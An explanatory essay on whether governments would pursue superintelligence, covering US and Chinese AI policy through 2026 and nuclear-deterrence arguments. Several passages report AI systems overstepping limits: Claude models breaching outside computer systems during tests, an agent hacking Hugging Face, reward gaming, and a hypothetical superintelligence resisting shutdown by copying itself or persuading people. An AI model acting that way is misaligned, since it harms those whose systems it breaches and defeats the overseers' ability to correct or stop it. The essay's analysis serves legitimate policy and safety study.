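# Would governments pursue superintelligence, and why might they accept its risks?

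## What would it mean for a government to pursue superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are working towards it, and some politicians and security analysts want their own state to get there before a rival does. Many researchers fear that people could lose control of such a system, which would harm the state that built it along with everyone else. Whether governments would go ahead despite this risk depends on what they think they would gain and how they judge the danger.

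### The terms

Researchers usually treat superintelligence as the step after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A single AGI could draft a trade treaty, find the fault in a power station's control software and design a drug trial, each about as well as the best specialist. Estimates of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI could outdo people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to the paper, many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers hold that it already exists.

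Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Problem* that programs playing the board game Go went, within about a year, from never winning a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Those programs are superhuman only at Go, whereas a superintelligence would have the same kind of superiority in scientific research, persuasion, military planning and almost everything else that people do by thinking. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, count only economically relevant domains and concede that no agreed definition exists. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to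 be a real risk.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. This is difficult partly because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a capable system often finds unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, so developers can't tell from that behaviour which goals a system has.

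Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real computer systems. The test instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. How much weight to give the models' faults is contentious. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, in a letter that it later walked back.

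Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A brief and partial case occurred in July 2026, when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) hacked the AI firm Hugging Face during testing by OpenAI. The break-in surprised OpenAI's officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), and in August the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. A developer that had fully lost control of its AI would not be able to respond this way.

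Rendall and colleagues explain why switching off a superintelligence might be impossible. Shutdown would defeat almost any aim the system had, so it would have reason to prevent it, for instance by spreading copies of itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running. Even without malice or consciousness, the system could harm people if pursuing its goal used up resources they depend on.

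### Four degrees of pursuit

A government can pursue superintelligence without running a laboratory. In the weakest form of pursuit, it lets private firms try to build superintelligence when it could stop them. The Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning an AI race is an example. This counts as pursuit, though some would object, because a government that knows what a project is for and has the legal power to halt it makes a choice by letting it continue.

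Under subsidy, the state goes a step further and pays part of the cost through research grants, cheap electricity, tax relief or large contracts, while the firms still decide what to build. Under direction, the firms keep ownership but officials make the important decisions, such as which systems to train, how to guard them and who may use them.

At its most involved, a government owns the project and holds the finished system. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original project combined government ownership with government direction of private companies, since the US Army ran it while companies such as DuPont built and operated some of its plants.

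The degrees of pursuit differ in how much control the government gets over the finished system. A government that owns the system can direct it. One that has only permitted the work must buy access, legislate for it or seize the system, and a company able to build superintelligence might be able to refuse. But if the system escapes control, the danger is about the same whoever owned it. Permission can therefore leave a state with all of the risk and only part of the power, which is one reason a government that starts by permitting the work may later take a larger role.

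Any of the four can follow from a declared goal, where a government announces that it wants superintelligence and organises to get it. They can also follow from drift, where officials welcome one model because it defends computer networks, then a better one because it speeds up drug research, without anyone ever voting on superintelligence. Drift could accelerate. AI already helps engineers build better AI, and if each generation made the next come sooner, the result might be what researchers call an intelligence explosion, a very fast run of improvements that ends far above human level.

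There are signs of such feedback. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which drew on an analysis by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems and their risks. Outsiders can check little of that analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A government that relied on published reports would have trouble telling how far the drift had gone.

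Official language does not settle whether a state has declared superintelligence as its goal. The Trump administration has announced "global AI dominance" as its aim, but dominance concerns rank among nations, and a country could rank first with systems well short of superintelligence. American documents are even harder to interpret now that the US government calls every kind of AI "Super Intelligence". A company may also declare the goal when its government has not. Roussel and colleagues give the example of Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese firm Alibaba, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

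### The argument and the counter-argument

The argument that governments would pursue superintelligence, even knowing that they might lose control of it, rests on four premises:

1. Superintelligence would give a state power over its rivals.
2. It would give the people who govern power over their own citizens.
3. People who govern want that power, or fear that others will have it.
4. The risk of losing control looks to them small, or shared, or better than losing.

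The argument does not need both of the first two premises, because either one would give a government a motive. The third requires either ambition or fear. Fear is the weaker assumption, because a government that does not want to dominate anyone may still join a race if it cannot tell what its rival intends.

Concern for safety can also be a reason to race. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to work on alignment at the critical moment. He also feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues think that fear is reasonable but point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home.

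Under the fourth premise, officials may pursue superintelligence despite its risks for any of three reasons. They may think the risk is small, because they regard the subject as science fiction or because they trust their engineers. They may think they would face the risk anyway, since an escaped superintelligence would threaten every country, including those that had abstained. A government that expects its rival to build one therefore cannot make itself safe by stopping. Or they may recognize the risk and still prefer it to defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control".

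The counter-argument is that no ruler would want a superintelligence they could not control, because the power it offers over rivals and citizens is worth having only for someone who commands it. Rulers watch generals and police chiefs who grow too strong for the same reason, and a superintelligence that ignored orders would be far more dangerous than any general. In international relations terms, Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control might take the top place itself.

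On this view, a catastrophe that ruins both sides is worse than defeat by a rival. Roussel and colleagues use the term "safe loss" for a defeat in which the rival keeps its system under control. The loser gives up supremacy but may still share in the benefits of the technology. Their model of the race shows that, under certain conditions, a government that thought catastrophe likely enough, and bad enough, would have selfish reasons to halt.

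The two sides agree on more than they first appear to. Those who make the counter-argument accept the third premise, since they assume that rulers like power and want to keep it. They accept the first two only on the condition that the system obeys, and they reject the fourth. Those who expect governments to press on dispute the assumption that rulers would recognise an uncontrollable system in advance. Nobody can demonstrate a disobedient superintelligence before one has been built, and the people who want to build one will have a strong incentive to promise that it will obey. Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever its true size. Drift makes the problem worse, because a government that would never order an uncontrollable system might still end up with one by approving a long series of controllable ones.

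Fearon instead questions the first premise, arguing that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. Others question the third premise, at least as it applies to China. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, but warn that it may start if it comes to believe the story.

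### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Much of the disagreement is about what rulers will believe about controlling superintelligence, and for now they can judge only from the AI systems that precede it. The leading systems work as agents on long tasks, including improving AI. Mowshowitz cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development work.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the harm its models might do. The company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a blogger noted in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic justified the rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice.

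METR checked the reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

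METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited, and a government that succeeded in pursuing superintelligence would remove that reason. The change might also come with little notice. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might shift suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

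Researchers inside the companies hold a similar mixture of views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about later ones. Another researcher at the company puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Such numbers are personal judgements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says the science of loss-of-control risk is nascent, with no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models trustworthy or only good at the tests.

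This evidence does not firmly establish whether the fourth premise is true or false. But a government can no longer easily claim that nobody raised the matter. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face break-in and the wider pattern of risks from AI agents.

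## Are governments pursuing superintelligence now?

Neither the United States nor China has announced a programme to build superintelligence. Both governments let companies pursue it and spend public money on things those companies need, such as chips, electricity and research. Permission and subsidy are the two weaker degrees of pursuit, though China directs its firms more than the United States does. The argument that either government is pursuing superintelligence more strongly rests largely on official language, and the US government's language changed in September 2026.

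### What American officials say they want

The most explicit American call for a state programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in November 2024. It described AGI as AI that equals or betters people in all cognitive domains and outdoes the sharpest minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. The steps it proposed were more modest than the name suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies the priority rating that the Pentagon keeps for its most urgent orders. The companies would still own what they built. In effect, the commission proposed a large subsidy with some government direction, which Congress was free to reject.

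The Trump administration instead made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in a January 2025 order that gave officials 180 days to write a plan (Federal Register, 2025). The plan, *Winning the Race*, appeared that July and is in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It proposes about 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, but sets no target for AGI or superintelligence. In the plan, winning means having the largest AI "ecosystem", on the grounds that the country that has it will set the world's standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits.

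The plan describes the control problem, at least in outline. It says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and it proposes more research on interpretability and control. But it presents this poor understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, not as a reason to build more slowly.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, so a program that forecasts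 demand for hospital beds counts as SI.

The name seems to have had little to do with capability. Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. According to Stanciuc, the order mentions no other consultation.

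The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. It is unclear whether he met the 28 November deadline. His draft could matter more than the renaming. If it repeated the old definition, "Super Intelligence" would remain a label for all AI, but if it required superhuman ability, existing slogans about winning would become a declared goal of building superhuman AI.

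One such slogan heads *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a page on the government's website si.gov: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The reason given for racing is that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the rewards. That sentence comes from the 2025 plan, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few other words changed. The initiatives on the page include faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology and a competition for schools. They would suit a government that wanted its AI industry to stay ahead, even if it had never considered superintelligence.

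There is still some reason to take the slogan seriously, because several of the companies that the administration works with use "superintelligence" in its technical sense. Meta, for example, calls its AI division Superintelligence Labs. An official who is instructed to win a race for "Super Intelligence", and who hears such companies describe their plans, may stop noticing that they mean something different by the term. The government could then take on the companies' goal because it had already used the same name for an older goal of its own.

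### What the United States allows

The US government has moved towards more contact with developers of the most capable models, but not towards power over them. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing at the last moment. binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

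The order is mainly about cyberattacks, and early access gives defenders time to find weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order's stated policy is to promote innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). Thirty days of early access may be enough to patch important software, but it comes too late to affect the decision to build a model, because the developer has already finished training it and may have been using it internally for months.

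In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the meeting produced another voluntary framework. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the government did not publish the framework, which annoyed smaller developers. So outsiders cannot easily tell what officials have asked for, or what they would do if a model alarmed them.

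In September, on the day of the renaming order, the heads of the largest companies signed a separate accord, as Compton reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and it is voluntary, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). If a company came to suspect that its next system might escape control, its own managers and directors would decide whether to stop.

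Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sums up the terms of the meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump had already promised at the UN to encourage the technology and not to rein it in, as Stan reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). The administration is knowingly permitting the developers to proceed, since it has discussed the risks with them and heard what they intend to build.

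The federal government may yet take a larger role. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury are also members. The group has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibility should be, according to Ruberry in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). But Trump has already said the group will coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A recommendation to halt would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

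Some members of Congress want such a halt. A bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was operating. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would also ban AGI and arguably some systems already in use. The bill has not become law, but it shows that the United States could reverse its policy of allowing superintelligence development.

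### What the United States pays for

The closest thing to an American state project to build superintelligence is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*) and compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project (Morrison Foerster, *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*). The Energy Department leads the work, and si.gov lists 15 federal agencies as participants, along with universities, companies and the department's national laboratories.

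The mission is meant to speed up science. Officials are to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train specialised models and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. The order also provides for partnerships with outsiders who have advanced AI, presumably including the large technology firms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*. The article also notes similarities to a 2024 Energy Department initiative under President Biden. Genesis therefore looks more like an expansion of existing research policy than the start of a crash programme.

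Genesis's budget supports the same conclusion. An executive order cannot create new money, and the Energy Department's first funding announcement, in December 2025, came to a little over $320 million. That is roughly 1% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a first instalment against a total cost. But private money overwhelmingly funds whatever progress the United States is making toward superintelligence. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI.

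Other public support goes directly to companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which gave it no claim on any AI system. Genesis could still lead further than its founders intend. Agents that can run experiments in chemistry might also run experiments in machine learning, and a government that depended on these agents for science would want the next generation too.

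### American chips for China

Training and running the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China. If the administration thought the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all others, it would be very reluctant to give up these restrictions.

The Trump administration has loosened US controls on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed that decision in July and agreed in August to take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to consider applications case by case,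 rather than presume that it would refuse them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were not included.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that American chip sales of this kind would keep Chinese developers using American software and take away customers that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, needs to catch up. His argument makes sense if the race is for market share, which is how the Action Plan defines winning, but much less sense if the race is to a single decisive invention. A lead in sales ten years from now would matter little to a country whose rival had already built superintelligence.

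The sales are therefore good evidence that the administration, at least up to January 2026, did not act as if it were in a race to superintelligence. They are weaker evidence of what it believes, because officials disagree among themselves, Nvidia lobbies hard, and a president may want the revenue. The administration may also think that selling an older chip in limited numbers reduces the United States' lead only slightly. The sales are not evidence of restraint at home, where the same administration has removed obstacles to building data centres as fast as companies can pay for them.

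### What China plans and pays for

Chinese official plans are mostly about using AI. The main one is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It calls for AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets targets for adoption but none for how capable the best model should be. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035.

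The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, builds on this. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the plan endorse AI Plus across the whole economy and call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and a few other technologies where China depends on other countries. Greater self-sufficiency in chips would help China build superintelligence, but it would also help China withstand sanctions, which it has plenty of reason to fear.

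At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". That September, a body under China's internet regulator published a second version of its AI safety framework, which includes the possibility that AI could escape human control. In official statements, Chinese leaders recognise the risk at least as clearly as American leaders do. But in Chinese policy "controllable" often means that a technology does not rely on foreign suppliers, and the regulator's routine checks on chatbots largely concern political content.

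Public funding is substantial but not enormous. The Chinese state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, and a 344 billion yuan fund supports the chip industry. Cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time, and some local governments have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund.

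Alibaba is also the firm that has talked most openly about superintelligence. When Eddie Wu presented its roadmap in September 2025, he described AGI as only a starting point. In his account, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. NBC News reported the following month that some people in the United States had begun to notice such talk.

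Wu does not speak for the Chinese state, but he could hardly pursue his roadmap against its wishes. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. The government could likewise stop Alibaba's research programme, but so far it has let it continue. Beijing also directs companies as well as permitting their work. In 2025, for instance, it pressed them not to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, overriding their own judgement about what they needed, though this probably slowed them down.

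### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American sources, and this record fits his view well. The targets in Chinese plans are for adoption. Xi and his colleagues talk about factories, hospitals and self-reliance, and have never publicly set superintelligence as a national goal. China's pressure against buying Nvidia chips is especially strong evidence against such a race. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would surely get every good chip it could and worry about its domestic suppliers later. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story spreads anyway because some of the American companies and officials who tell it would benefit from looser rules or larger budgets.

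Other analysts cite evidence that China is turning towards AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support, has AGI as its stated purpose. Its director, Zhu Songchun, proposed in 2023 that China give AGI the same strategic standing it once gave its atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and satellite programmes. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have argued that American observers underrate such efforts because they look only at large language models, while Chinese institutes are also pursuing AGI through brain science and robots that learn from the physical world.

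Analysts on this side can add that plans for adoption are compatible with a race. Widespread use brings in revenue and data, trains engineers and creates demand for better models, so a country that is some way behind might sensibly start with adoption. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has said that his aim is AGI, and in February 2025 Xi invited him and other business leaders to a meeting in Beijing. China's leaders must know what its best laboratories are trying to do. They could also have a secret programme, or start one later, without changing the text of AI Plus.

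Much of the dispute comes from treating "China" as one actor. Some Chinese companies and scientists do want to build AGI or superintelligence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is weaker if applied to them. But there is little evidence that the state has adopted their goal. Zhu and the American commission that called for a Manhattan Project both advised a national effort, and neither country's leadership announced one. If Wu's speech shows that China is racing, then the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show that the United States, whose government says on a website that it is racing, is doing so harder and with more money.

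Secrecy limits how confident anyone can be. A large hidden project would need many chips, much electricity and many of the country's best researchers, and some of this would probably be visible from abroad, though a small project might not be. The lack of a declared goal is also less reassuring than it sounds, since talk of a race could start one, as Rendall and colleagues warn. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart while their officials were meeting to discuss AI governance. If Chinese leaders came to believe si.gov, they could move fairly quickly from permitting and subsidising companies' work to running a national programme, since they already have an authority over companies that Washington has not claimed.

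### Other states

Few other governments have put anything comparable in writing. Russia's 2019 national AI strategy is an exception. It discusses "universal (strong)" AI that could think and adapt as people do, and describes this as a difficult scientific problem whose solution could have both good and bad consequences, but its practical targets are for research, training and adoption. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed a public unit to secure the country a stake in frontier AI, mainly through partnerships with private firms. The United Arab Emirates wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031, and a research institute owned by Abu Dhabi's government develops the Falcon language models. In form this is state ownership, the fourth degree of pursuit, but the Falcon models have never been close to the most capable, and the Emirati strategy does not mention superintelligence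 as an aim.

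## What could superintelligence give a state over its rivals?

American and Chinese plans mostly concern markets, standards and self-reliance. People who want a government to aim for superintelligence usually want something bigger, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in 2014. It requires much more than the strongest army. The United States has had the world's most powerful armed forces for decades, yet it cannot dictate to Russia, China or even North Korea.

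### How a small lead could grow

The argument begins with a possible intelligence explosion. A developer with enough chips could run a huge number of AI systems that do research day and night. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial guide to his 2024 essays.

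Suppose that AI takes over research in a country six months ahead of its rival, and progress there becomes ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made as much progress as would once have taken five years. The rival then speeds up too, so it stays six months behind, but the gap between the two countries' systems now equals five years of progress at the old speed.

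Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance of a tenfold acceleration in technological progress within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The question was about technology in general. To gain an advantage over its rivals, a state would have to turn faster research into weapons, intelligence or wealth.

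*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes economic and military advantages that superintelligence could give a state. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect AI agents to turn capital into labour. A country could then add AI workers by buying chips, and its power would depend less on the size of its population. They also call superintelligence a way to "fast-track all future military innovation".

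They distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most disputes but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might do this with better drones, or with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed another country's power grid and other critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, leaving them at its mercy. Only the second is clearly a decisive strategic advantage.

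In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* series, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He compared this to the advantage of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which used better sensors, stealth aircraft and guided bombs to rout a large Iraqi army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition's technology was perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead. If superintelligence compressed decades of technological progress into a few years, he argued, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

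### The nuclear test

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest test of Aschenbrenner's argument, because Russia and China have nuclear weapons and Iraq in 1991 did not. A state deters nuclear attack mainly through its second-strike capability, the ability to destroy an attacker's cities after being struck first. Nuclear powers preserve this ability by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or keeping them moving on trucks. To overcome this deterrent, a superintelligence would have to help its owner destroy all of these weapons before launch or stop almost all of them afterwards.

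To destroy a rival's nuclear forces, an attacker would have to find every submarine at sea, perhaps by combining faint signals from a vast number of sensors to make the ocean "transparent", as Hendrycks and colleagues put it. It would also have to find the mobile launchers, bombers and any buried stores of warheads, and then hit everything almost simultaneously. Even one surviving submarine could be enough for devastating retaliation, since an American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

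James Fearon thinks no AI could make such an attack reliable. He gives his reasons in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. His use of "AGI" includes superintelligence.

One of his reasons is that a first strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work as planned. If an attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that they all succeeded would be only about 37%. An attacker could improve these odds by aiming several weapons at each target. But nobody could rehearse the whole attack to learn the true odds, so a leader would have to rely on a simulation and risk losing the country's cities if it was wrong.

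Fearon also expects the defender to respond. It could build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks to keep hackers out, and choose its submarines' routes at random so that even the cleverest adversary couldn't predict them. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. The defender would not need its own AGI for many of these measures.

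Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects that a defender must track. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. Fearon thinks that the same problem would defeat a missile shield. He also suggests that an enemy could avoid missile defences altogether by smuggling small nuclear devices into a country, as smugglers already do with large quantities of drugs.

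If Fearon is right, even enormous growth would not let the leading state conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its bombs make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one.

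There are two serious replies. The first is that countermeasures take time, so a state with a long enough lead might strike before its rival had rebuilt its command systems or moved its submarines. The rival might not even know that it needed to. The second is that Fearon may be underestimating what a superintelligence could invent. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about how one might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to imagine how humans could defeat them.

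Fearon answers the second reply by arguing that if an AI might be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to acquire such godlike powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. He concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would overcome his countermeasures, but says nuclear weapons might then not be among the five worst problems.

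The reply about time is harder for Fearon to dismiss. His argument is strong if the leading state is a few months ahead and needs years to build new weapons, but it is less reassuring if AI can also build them quickly. Nuclear weapons also protect only the nine states that have them. Fearon accepts that AI could bring real military gains against states without them, and in disputes too small to be worth a nuclear war. He gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

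### A current example: broken codes

A recent discovery is an example of a smaller advantage. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

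*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer confirmed that the finding was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. So for a time the US government had important knowledge about encryption used around the world and could choose which allies to share it with.

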